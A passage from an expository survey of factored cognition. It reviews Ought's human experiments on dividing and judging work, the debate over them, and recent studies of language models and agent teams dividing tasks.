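Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do substantially better on the same division if the debaters can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. If every division in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reliably detecting a false conclusion takes a number of verdicts proportional to ρᵈ, even if Bob is honest and can see the entire tree. Some classical methods for checking computations avoid such limits by using the inner workings of the program they check. Applying them here would require something like the source code of human judgment, and Li and colleagues consider that implausible.

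## Ought's experiments with people and the dispute over them

In 2018, Ought was planning to test with people whether hard thinking can be divided, as Christiano had suggested in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Ought had so far run only informal trials with one person at a time, according to its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018). Someone who works through a whole tree alone remembers the other branches, which a copy in HCH has never seen. Ought wanted to know how much harder the work becomes when the workers are isolated.

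### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay experiment for Ought. A programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The programmers shared an online document and a code editor. They could organise the work as they liked and did not have to split the problem into subquestions.

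The problems came from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical puzzles requiring a short program and checks the answers automatically. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but for 100 there are more than 190 million, so a program that lists them all is slow. A faster program can split the sums that use numbers up to k into those that don't contain k and those that do, and count the second group by taking one k away from each sum. A player who wrote this down would give the next player a clear task, whereas a page of failed attempts would take the next player ten minutes to read.

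The experiment attracted 103 volunteers, who started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind. The relay teams spent an average of 72 minutes on each, and every newcomer used part of that time to catch up. Many of the 36 failures therefore show only that the relay was slow, because the chains stopped before anyone could tell whether they would have succeeded. Some of the failed chains came close; on a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong by one part in a hundred million. On another problem, Prize Strings, three players built on each other's work and quickly found the right answer.

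The longest chain had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. Their problem was about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, such as 9876543210. The program recorded which digits had appeared, but one faulty line marked the first digit as missing, so 9876543210 would seem to have no 9. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and probably contributed to the failure. The players could see on the website that an answer was wrong, but not which line caused the error. To find that line, a player had to understand both the problem and a long program within ten minutes.

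Ought found it useful for players to spend part of their turn preparing for the next one, for instance by restating the problem more simply. Tests for each part of the code and a list of tasks that marked which ones were ready to start also helped. Players began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so that others would know what to skip. One player later recalled making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. On a problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast primality test, which took ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem. At other times the same player found a ten-page document and spent the whole turn reading it.

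Ought did not run a controlled comparison with people working alone, so it concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. The players also varied greatly in skill, and Ought notes that some could not have solved these problems even without interruptions. A chain might therefore have failed because the work was divided or because nobody in it was good enough at mathematics.

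The relay also differed from HCH in ways that make its results hard to apply to HCH. Each player could see the whole problem and everything written so far, which a copy deep in the tree cannot. But the work passed from one stranger to the next, so no player could delegate several subquestions and combine the answers.

### Question trees in Mosaic

Ought's web application Mosaic came closer to HCH. It showed each participant one workspace, with a question and room to ask subquestions, and hid the rest of the tree. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten participants from AI research organisations. In six of them, participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace in every session but the last.

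A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, so dividing the work made it take at least six times as long. The participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but the sessions had not shown this.

Part of the slowness came from the rules. The 90-second limit forced people to divide their work, but it also made them frantic. Ought came to prefer a limit on how much text could enter and leave a workspace, such as 400 characters each way. The participants also lacked shared habits. For example, they had not agreed whether to use time left in their budget or give it back.

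To make the trees smaller, Ought added oracles, participants with unlimited time and full background information. An oracle answered the subquestions that were clearly easy to divide further and left the doubtful ones to the other participants. This let more trees finish, but Ought had to assume that division would have worked wherever an oracle answered.

The update concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments had probably not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. SAT questions are an undemanding test because one person can hold the whole passage in mind, and the only obstacle is one the experimenters imposed.

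### From producing answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people divide up the work of producing answers to having them divide up the work of judging answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with a question about the nouns in a sentence. Participants had to list the nouns under the old design, whereas the new one had them decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer.

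Ought had several reasons for the change. Checking is often easier than solving, as with a completed Sudoku. If an expert or an AI can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild that ability from small pieces. The old trees had also become so large that only oracles could keep them manageable. Finally, a model can learn to imitate a list of good answers, but the list doesn't provide a measure of how bad a different answer is, whereas a method of judging can be used to score anything the model produces. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, described the switch as a move from imitation to learning from rewards. The switch therefore moved the experiments towards the reward-maximising version of HCH, in which persuasive wrong answers are a greater danger.

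The new experiments were a game about album reviews. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album but could read only 650 characters, far too few for the whole review. Two experts had read it. One gave an honest answer, and the other gave a wrong one and tried to make it sound right. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new game, in which a different judge chose between the two experts' replies and could ask questions too. This continued until a judge decided without asking any.

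If every judge asked all six questions, a tree with three levels below the root would need 259 judges. One real tree ran for more than two months and never produced an answer at the root. It had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Ought then introduced a version in which the experts agreed on a single path through the tree and conceded the rest. This made the games short enough to finish but vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, as debate is.

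Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Most of those that emerged relied on details of the game and would not have carried over to other questions. Even Ought's staff found it hard to invent better ones, and concluded that a few people needed to work on this full time. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that the method reliably picked the honest answer.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

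One strategy from the game was for the experts to write out a complete argument at the start and for judges to check it piece by piece. Ought tested a similar idea in its most careful experiment with people, which William Saunders and colleagues described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020). The experiment used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it, choosing one whose truth or falsehood was at least 90% certain. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

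The judges never saw the review. Some saw only the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely that subclaim was. At least four people judged each step. The experimenters then applied a weakest-link rule, accepting a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw the claim alone. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims connected the quotations to the claim, and trees averaged 4.2 steps. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments across 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones.

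In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classified correctly. The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two additional trees that had too few judgments at depth 2.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
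| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method accepted only one false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. The rule takes one judgment from those the judges gave, such as the middle one or one near the bottom, and passes the step if that judgment exceeds a threshold. Ought chose the combination of judgment and threshold that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping precision above 80%. The first row of the table shows how much this can help. At depth 0 the judges knew nothing about the review, and when they guessed whether each claim was true, they got 20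 out of 51 right. The best settings still gave them perfect precision, because the only two claims that passed were both true.

Other settings gave quite different results at depth 2.

| Judgment used | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (about the lowest) | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile (the middle) | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

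Suppose four judges give a step probabilities of 20%, 80%, 90% and 90%. The step fails under the first rule because one judge doubts it, but passes under the other two. If they give 30%, 60%, 70% and 90%, it passes under the first two rules and fails under the third. The settings mattered because judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Most judges also leaned towards believing what they read, and the average judgment was usually above 50% even for false claims.

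Strong doubt was more informative. Ought looked for trees with at least one step that a quarter of the judges gave a probability below about 25%. Nine of these trees were for false claims and only one was for a true claim. This is the best evidence in the experiment that isolated judges can detect a bad argument without seeing all of it.

The experiment did not show whether deeper trees work better, which is the more important question for HCH. With depth-2 trees, judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim than with depth-1 trees. Some depth-2 judges could read more text than the depth-1 judges, so even this small difference may not come from the extra level. Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree.

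The weakest-link rule would also reject more true claims in larger trees. If each sound step passes with the same probability, independently of the others, accepting 42% of true claims over 4.2 steps implies a probability of about 81% per step. With 20 steps, the rule would accept fewer than 2% of true claims. Deeper trees would need judges who agree much more, or a rule that can accept a conclusion despite a few doubtful steps.

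### How the judges lost the context

One false claim, in Ought's simplified wording, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as rich kids angry at their parents and called the film a movie about slumming brats. A judge who saw only these quotations could reasonably conclude that the activists were teenagers. But anyone who read the whole review could tell that the critic was mocking immature people in their twenties, because one of the activists, for example, had graduated from college.

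The second expert had to correct this impression with quotations of at most 200 characters, while a full review might run to 5,000. The evidence about the characters' ages was scattered across the review, and no short passage contained enough of it. In Ought's description of this pattern, the false claim seems more than 60% likely given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. Even if everyone in the tree reasons well from what they see, the tree will still accept the claim. Asking more judges to read the same quotation won't help.

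In another tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that it criticised Chinese communism, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics, so the subclaims did not prove the claim, though together they seemed to. The second expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing.

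Similar problems led judges to reject true claims. A critic can show over several paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words and building larger trees. These changes would probably have fixed the problem with the claim about China, since one sentence is enough to explain the gap. The activists are a harder case. A judge could ask about age, but nothing in the quotations suggests that it matters.

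### Why Ought turned to language models

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, at first a tool for making forecasts. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) announced the results on a forum. In response, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether these results were the last, since they did not seem very conclusive. That October, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still listed factored cognition among the "yet unproven" approaches.

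Ought explained the decision more fully in 2022 while answering questions on another forum. Choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. Its researchers had no strong reason to prefer essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. Ought wrote that when an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to apply to real uses, whereas a product with real users at least settled which tasks mattered.

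By then, language models could also do some of the work that had taken weeks of volunteers' time. Stuhlmüller called the work with models the natural continuation of the experiments with people. He had earlier defended keeping those experiments small, arguing that they were meant to improve the set-up, not to collect data. This is a fair description of the 2018 sessions, whose design changed almost weekly. It also makes them weak evidence for or against the claim that factored cognition works.

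### The argument from organisations

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the question could already be answered from everyday economic life. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy, and guessed that anyone who had done intellectual work in a company with more than a dozen people would know that people divide problems badly. He added that companies would profit enormously from a general method for dividing them well, but still don't have one. Wentworth presented the piece as an uncharitable rant that expressed his intuitions, not his considered view.

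In one example, Wentworth describes a business owner who knows what the business needs and works with a lawyer on a contract. Because neither knows the other's field, he expects them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would. He had seen the same happen with product designers and programmers.

He is probably right about this, but iterated amplification requires only that the owner and the lawyer together do better than the owner alone. They usually do, which is why people hire lawyers. The example counts against the stronger claim that dividing the work loses nothing.

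Wentworth also cited the relay, which a participant had described to him. As he retold it, each person had about five minutes, the shared notes were mostly useless, and players kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. The turns actually lasted ten minutes, though Wentworth said he was unsure of the figure. He added that the story basically matched Ought's own report, but it matches only in part. The report describes messy notes and slow progress, but doesn't mention anyone who solved problems by ignoring the notes. In its account of Prize Strings, the players succeeded by using each other's work. The participant's story may be true of some of the other solved problems.

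A commenter with experience of engineering teams explained why work is hard to divide. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and develop heavily overlapping knowledge. If 100 people each spent a tenth of the time, the project would fail. The commenter blamed leaky abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that omit details that later turn out to matter. In the commenter's old job, the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes to change the software, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something else. Only someone who knew about both could see this. In the transit example, a copy estimating the cost of a tunnel under a river may never learn that moving one station would make the tunnel unnecessary.

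Another commenter had the opposite intuition, arguing that groups clearly achieve things individuals can't and that the value of successful start-ups rises roughly in line with the number of employees. Wentworth replied that a company may hire more people because it has become valuable. He also pointed out that 100 people can match anything one person does in a month by letting one of them do it. The success of large groups therefore doesn't show that they could succeed if each member did only a small, simple part.

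Wentworth accepts that many problems can be divided, citing assembly lines and competitive markets, and he is more optimistic about mathematics than about problems that involve the real world. He doubts that division can be the main way to make AI safe, because a single essential subproblem that nobody can divide would spoil the result. This is a strong objection to the claim that a tree can match any reasoning people need to trust, but a weaker one to using factored cognition for some tasks and other methods for the rest.

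### Whether shared goals remove the problem

Wei Dai objected that HCH would not have two of the main problems of real organisations. People in a company have different interests, even when most of them mean well, and their time is expensive, so companies have to economise on coordinators. Copies of Hugh all want the same thing, and the imagined tree has as many of them as it needs. Economic theories of why firms exist and why they waste resources mostly assume that people have conflicting interests. Wei Dai argued that most of the waste in these theories would disappear without this assumption.

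Wentworth had studied the same theories and drawn a different lesson. He thought it was hard to work out which actions contributed to a result and how much they were worth, even when everyone has the same goal. Prices help people share resources partly because they carry information about what things cost. He had worked at start-ups with about 20 people who were mostly trying to help each other but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

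Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, yet they spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they estimated the risk of infection and paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance. This removed most of the negotiation.

The example supports Wentworth's claim that coordination is difficult even among people who trust each other. But it also shows that a good rule can remove much of the difficulty, and copies of Hugh could adopt such rules too. The call budgets that Ought proposed for HCH already work a little like prices, since each copy can tell from its budget how much effort a subquestion is worth.

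Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, replied that such detailed work might not be a serious problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. This is true of work that Hugh can delegate, but the copy at the root still has to absorb the results in 15 minutes. More helpers could write him a better summary, but they would have to know what he needs to hear. The judges of the film reviews had the same difficulty, although their experts had read everything.

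One commenter suggested that HCH could spend 99% of its effort on designing good rules, training the copies and checking their work, which no company could do. Wentworth answered that the copies would have to work out how to do all this themselves, and that doing so might be as hard as the alignment problem they were supposed to solve. He also expected persuasive false messages to spread through the tree.

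### A prediction made in advance

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with Wei Dai and gave further reasons to expect HCH to do better than a bureaucracy. An AI system can use the same model at every node, so its designers need to develop a way of working together only once, whereas a company has to teach its methods to every employee. Shah thought the relay players would have done much better with an agreed method. The tree would also be far larger than any organisation, since 100 rounds of amplification correspond to about 2¹⁰⁰ workers if each model asks two subquestions. Finally, outsiders impose rules on large organisations that they would not impose on an AI system's internal workings.

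Wentworth accepted the point about reusing one model, but said that if so much depended on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it with people right away. He found the point about size unconvincing, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah conceded that size helps only if a group of copies does at least slightly better than a smaller group, but expected this to be true of copies of Shah who had time to develop a method. Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would also do far better than he does alone, but warned that most people probably think this about themselves and are wrong.

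Shah also shared a prediction about the relay, written before anyone had played. Shah expected one difficult problem to take the relay more than 50 times as long as a single person, which meant over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. Under Shah's rough model, the players would never solve it unless one of them could do so alone in a single turn. Problems that take one person 45 minutes seemed much more feasible to Shah. Even then, Shah thought it plausible that the fifth player would work out the answer and ignore the first four, much as in the story Wentworth heard.

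Shah expected poor results and still had hope for HCH, so the poor results can't settle the disagreement between Shah and Wentworth. Suppose a sceptic gave the relay a 95% chance of going badly and an optimist gave it 85%. Someone who first thought them equally likely to be right about factored cognition should move only from 50% to 53% in favour of the sceptic after a bad relay. If the relay had gone well, that person should have moved to 75% in favour of the optimist. This may be why Ought ran tests it might well have expected to fail. Shah remembered Ought as looking for the hardest cases.

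### What the experiments could refute

Ought's experiments count against one version of factored cognition, in which ordinary people, given a time limit and some feedback, soon discover how to divide their work. Neither the relay players nor the judges of the album reviews did so, and Ought's staff also found it hard. The Mosaic sessions give a rough lower limit on how much dividing work slows beginners, since dividing a simple reading question made it at least six times slower. That slowdown would matter a great deal for a company, but much less for copies that run almost instantly.

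Ought's experiments were too small to refute the factored cognition hypothesis. The longest relay chain lasted less than seven hours, whereas a single step of amplification in Ought's thought experiment adds 25 hours. The argument trees had at most two levels. The participants were also not copies of one person, so they differed in skill and had to guess how a stranger would read their notes.

Even good results would have had limits, because one person could have solved nearly all of these tasks alone in an hour or two. If the groups had matched that person, the results would have shown that little is lost by dividing the work, but not that a tree can go beyond what each of its members could achieve with more time, which is what HCH is for.

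Another weakness of the hypothesis is that its defenders can explain any failure by asking for a larger tree, more practice or a better method. To test it properly, researchers would have to fix these in advance. They could train a stable team in one method, choose the rule for accepting an answer before collecting any data, and compare the team with individuals who have the same total time. They would then have to show that performance keeps improving as they add levels, on texts too long for any one judge to read. Ought's report on the film reviews lists several of these improvements for a future experiment, but Ought's later work on dividing up questions used language models instead of human participants.

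## Decomposition by language models

Ought's experiments were inconclusive partly because they depended on volunteers, who differed in skill and had only a few hours to spare. Language models remove these obstacles because a program can start thousands of copies of a model in the same state, control exactly what each one reads, and run them all at once. The million-step Towers of Hanoi run, for example, used more than three million calls to a model.

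When a tree of models fails at a task, it is hard to tell why, because the task may be impossible to divide or the model may simply be bad at dividing it. A success is also hard to interpret, because the tree may have succeeded only by doing more computation, which could have helped a single copy of the model just as much.

The early studies were small. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI had a version of GPT-3 summarise passages of a novel, then summarise the summaries until only one was left. Readers gave about 5% of the final summaries a score of six out of seven, which was roughly the average score for summaries written by people. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Ought's staff repeatedly looked for the faulty step in a decomposition and improved it. This raised a model's accuracy at describing the placebos used in medical trials from 25% to 65%. In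 Anthropic's *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), separate copies of a model answered the subquestions. This was slightly less accurate than having one copy write out its reasoning, but the final answers depended more on the written steps.

### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave models something very close to the pointers of strong HCH. Their system stores a long text outside the model. The root model receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words, and writes short programs that search the text, split it and send the pieces to other copies of the model. One program can send every line to a different copy, so asking ten thousand subquestions takes no more writing than asking one. The root can also store the answers and process them with another program,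 without reading them all.

One of the tests, OOLONG, contains a long list of questions such as "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?" The model has to classify each question by the kind of thing it asks for, then compare the totals for each kind. In a harder version, the model has to find all pairs of entries that meet some condition, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. The table gives scores out of 100. GPT-5 had the cheaper GPT-5-mini as its helper.

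| | GPT-5, totals | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, totals | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored text and programs, no helpers | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Helpers, depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Helpers, depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Helpers, depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The second row, with programs but no helpers, separates the value of programs from the value of division. On the pairs, GPT-5 scored 43.9 in this setting at an average cost of $0.69 per question. Three levels of helpers raised the score to 76.0 and lowered the cost to $0.39. On the totals, one level of helpers raised the score from 36.0 to 56.0 at nearly the same cost ($0.37 and $0.43), although GPT-5 alone, without programs or helpers, scored 44.0 for $0.14. There were only 50 questions about totals and 20 about pairs, so differences of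 a few points mean little.

On another test, the model had to answer questions from 1,000 documents, which together were far too long for GPT-5 to read at once. The system scored 88.0 without helpers and at most 92.0 with them, so most of the benefit came from storing the text outside the model.

Greater depth helped GPT-5 but often hurt Qwen3-Coder. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3-Coder's mistakes in writing programs. With more levels, a broken program far down the tree can spoil the answers above it.

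Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models and shorter texts, using 20 questions for each condition. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on OOLONG by itself, 60.0 with one level of recursion and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 seemed to improve from 0 to 42.1 with one level, but by itself it had often found the right answers and lost the points for writing them in the wrong format. Its score fell to 33.7 with two levels.

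One of DeepSeek's failures shows how a tree can stray from its original question. The model had to find some "special magic numbers" hidden in a text. With two levels of recursion, it once answered from general knowledge instead, returning 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which physicists call the magic numbers of atomic nuclei.

In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and Paul (2026) replaced the simple helpers with complete agents that can plan, use files and run programs. With GPT-5 as the model in both cases, this raised a coding agent's score on a version of OOLONG from 71.75% to 81.36%. Using the same model doesn't equalize computation, because every additional agent adds more.

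### Division or more computation

Suppose that a team of copies has accuracy p(team), that one copy making a single attempt has accuracy p(one), and that the best undivided method with the team's budget has accuracy p(same). Then

p(team) − p(one) = [p(same) − p(one)] + [p(team) − p(same)].

The left-hand bracket is the value of more computation and the right-hand bracket is the value of working as a team, but many studies report only their sum.

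Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example from a study of debate among five copies of a model. One copy answered 67.0% of questions correctly, a majority vote among the five opening answers reached 74.7%, and the debate that followed reached 71.5%. Voting therefore raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and debate then lowered it by 3.2. Comparing the debate only with the single copy would hide this loss and show a gain of 4.5 points.

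Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and often found this pattern. A team did better than a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did no better than repeated attempts by one model. Several of the studies tested teams that debate a whole question, so the audit is better evidence about the value of extra computation than about factored cognition.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested dividing questions more directly. Their questions required several linked facts, such as where the director of a particular film was born. In one arrangement, a planner split the question into ordered steps, each worker passed its result to the next, and all the workers shared one budget of thinking tokens. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.

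With 500 thinking tokens, a single copy averaged 39.0% across four models and two sets of questions. The chain of workers averaged 37.6%, and workers that solved separate parts in parallel averaged 34.2%. The chain did better than the single copy with 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning under either arrangement. At every larger budget, the single copy was the best or statistically tied with the best.

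They also gave a theoretical reason to expect this. A worker writes its message using only what it has read and thought, so the message can't contain more information about the right answer than the worker already had. A copy that sees everything could always write the same message to itself, so it should do at least as well.

This argument assumes that the copy makes perfect use of everything it reads. It also concerns information, but hard questions often require only more computation to answer. RSA-2048, for example, contains all the information needed to find its factors, but nobody has enough computing power to find them. Tran and Kiela accept that dividing the work can outperform a single copy when long or confusing texts keep that copy from using what it has read.

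### Which tasks divide well

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six types of task. They used nine models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each team as a whole the same maximum number of reasoning steps as a single agent. Teamwork lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all the tasks and teams, but the effect varied greatly.

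Financial analysis was the task best suited to being divided among agents. A coordinator could assign regulatory news to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combine their reports. The agents could work separately because none needed the others' findings. Dividing the work this way raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%.

Dividing the work among agents lowered scores most on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into position and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The average score fell from 56.8% for a single agent to between 17.0% and 34.6% for teams, depending on their type. In software engineering, where single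 agents already solved 52.2% of the problems, every type of team did slightly worse.

Although the teams and the single agent took equal numbers of steps, Kim and colleagues estimated that the teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens. The teams' gain in finance may therefore come partly from extra computation, and their losses in planning are more striking because they occurred despite it.

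A good coordinator can also change how it divides a task as results come in. In Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried's *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager splits a computer task into a network of subtasks, and adds, cancels or rewrites them after each report. On desktop and web tests, the system outperformed strong single agents by 3.4% to 25.5%. A copy of Hugh who asks all his questions at the start can't make such changes.

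### Long texts and costly handovers

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe the choice between a single agent and a team as a tradeoff. A single agent makes more mistakes as its record of the task grows, while a team loses information each time one agent hands work to another. They measured both effects on a task that involved reconciling financial records. Based on these measurements, their model predicted that dividing the work would start to help at a depth of 10 and would beat a single agent at depths of 20, 50 and 100.

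A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the balance. Suppose a single copy has a k in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at step k. If a new copy takes over after every ten steps, k starts again at one, but each handover has a 2% chance of losing something important. A stronger model is a quarter as likely to make a mistake at each step but just as likely to lose something important in each handover. The table gives the expected number of mistakes and losses.

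| Steps | Weaker model, undivided | Weaker model, divided | Stronger model, undivided | Stronger model, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 2.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Division helps the weaker model on tasks longer than 40 steps, but the stronger one only on tasks longer than 160. Better models may therefore gain less from dividing a given task, even if division still helps with longer ones.

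*When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which dividing simulated household tasks between agents helped two weaker models but not the strongest. One agent found an object and told another where it was. Dividing the work raised the weakest model's success rate from 36.6% to 54.5% and the middle one's from 50.7% to 55.2%. The strongest model succeeded 90.3% of the time alone and 89.5% with the work divided.

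They also tested whether hiding earlier work helps. In one condition, a single agent worked through the planned subtasks and kept its whole record. In another, a new agent did each subtask and received only a short message from the previous one. For trips that had to satisfy overall requirements, isolating the agents raised the middle model's success rate by 16.1 percentage points but lowered the strongest model's by 23.3, because the strongest model could use the details that the messages left out well. In office tasks that depended on exact names, times and earlier results, isolation hurt all three models.

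Isolation can also help a model learn. Suppose a model has to double 2, square the result and add 1, keeping only the last digit at each stage. The correct values are 4, 6 and 7. A model given the whole calculation may learn a shortcut, such as copying a number that usually appears in a certain place, whereas a model given only "square 4" has to learn how to square.

In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on such problems both ways. On problems like those used in training, the model given everything eventually did as well as the one given isolated subtasks. On problems that were only modestly longer, its accuracy collapsed, while the other model remained accurate. This is encouraging for iterated amplification, which relies on models that can handle larger questions than those they were trained on.

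### Who finds the division

In the experiments where decomposition works best, people have often supplied a good way to divide the task, as they did in the Towers of Hanoi run and the 2018 amplification experiments. In HCH, however, the copies have to find the subquestions themselves.

Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six systems that design their own teams of agents with a majority vote among five answers from one model. The tasks were science questions, hard mathematics, software problems and web research. The vote usually did at least as well, with the main exception being hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The teams cost up to ten times as much as the vote. Many of them gave several agents nearly the same job, and some did little more than take a vote at a higher cost.

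The researchers then built a task that can clearly be divided: working out from a month of share prices which of several investors could have reached a profit target first. The vote still beat the self-designed teams. But a team designed by experts, with separate agents extracting and calculating the figures for each investor, balanced accuracy and cost better than the vote did with every model except GPT-4o. An ordinary program compared the investors at the end, which removed one source of error.

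Zhang and colleagues compared given and self-chosen divisions by testing GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. The model either worked alone, divided each problem itself, or received hints about how to divide it.

| Subject | Alone | Own division | Division with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
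| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it chose how to divide a problem, but the hints more than made up the loss. It could evidently solve the parts once it had a way to organise them. This supports Harth's suggestion that choosing the right questions may be about as hard as solving the problem. The large gains in logic and chess are weaker evidence that division helps, because the system could also write and run programs, which suit both subjects.

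A model can also learn a method of division from examples. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained small models to determine which player could force a win in Go on a 4×4 board, using example searches from an exact solver. The first model wrote each search as a single record, the second could erase parts of its record and keep summaries, and the third sent each position to a copy of itself with a fresh record. All three were the same size and received the same amount of training. On searches longer than those used in training, the first model reproduced the whole search correctly in 1.0% of cases, the second in 5.6% and the third in 38.5%.

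The paper also proves that any problem a computer can solve can be divided so that each copy needs exponentially less text in view than a single copy working alone would. The proof resembles the one that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, and in both cases the tree may have to be exponentially deep. If the depth has a fixed limit, recursion can do no more than one copy that keeps summarising its notes. The theorem shows that suitable divisions exist, but a model still has to find them, and a practical tree may be too shallow to use them.

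### Proofs divided into lemmas

Mathematics has an advantage over most subjects because a computer can check both the parts of a proof and how they fit together. Several AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language that can verify every step. *LEAP* (2026) describes one that first tries to prove a statement directly. If that fails, it proposes lemmas, smaller statements that would help, and writes a proof of the original statement that assumes the lemmas. Once Lean accepts this proof, the system works on each lemma in the same way.

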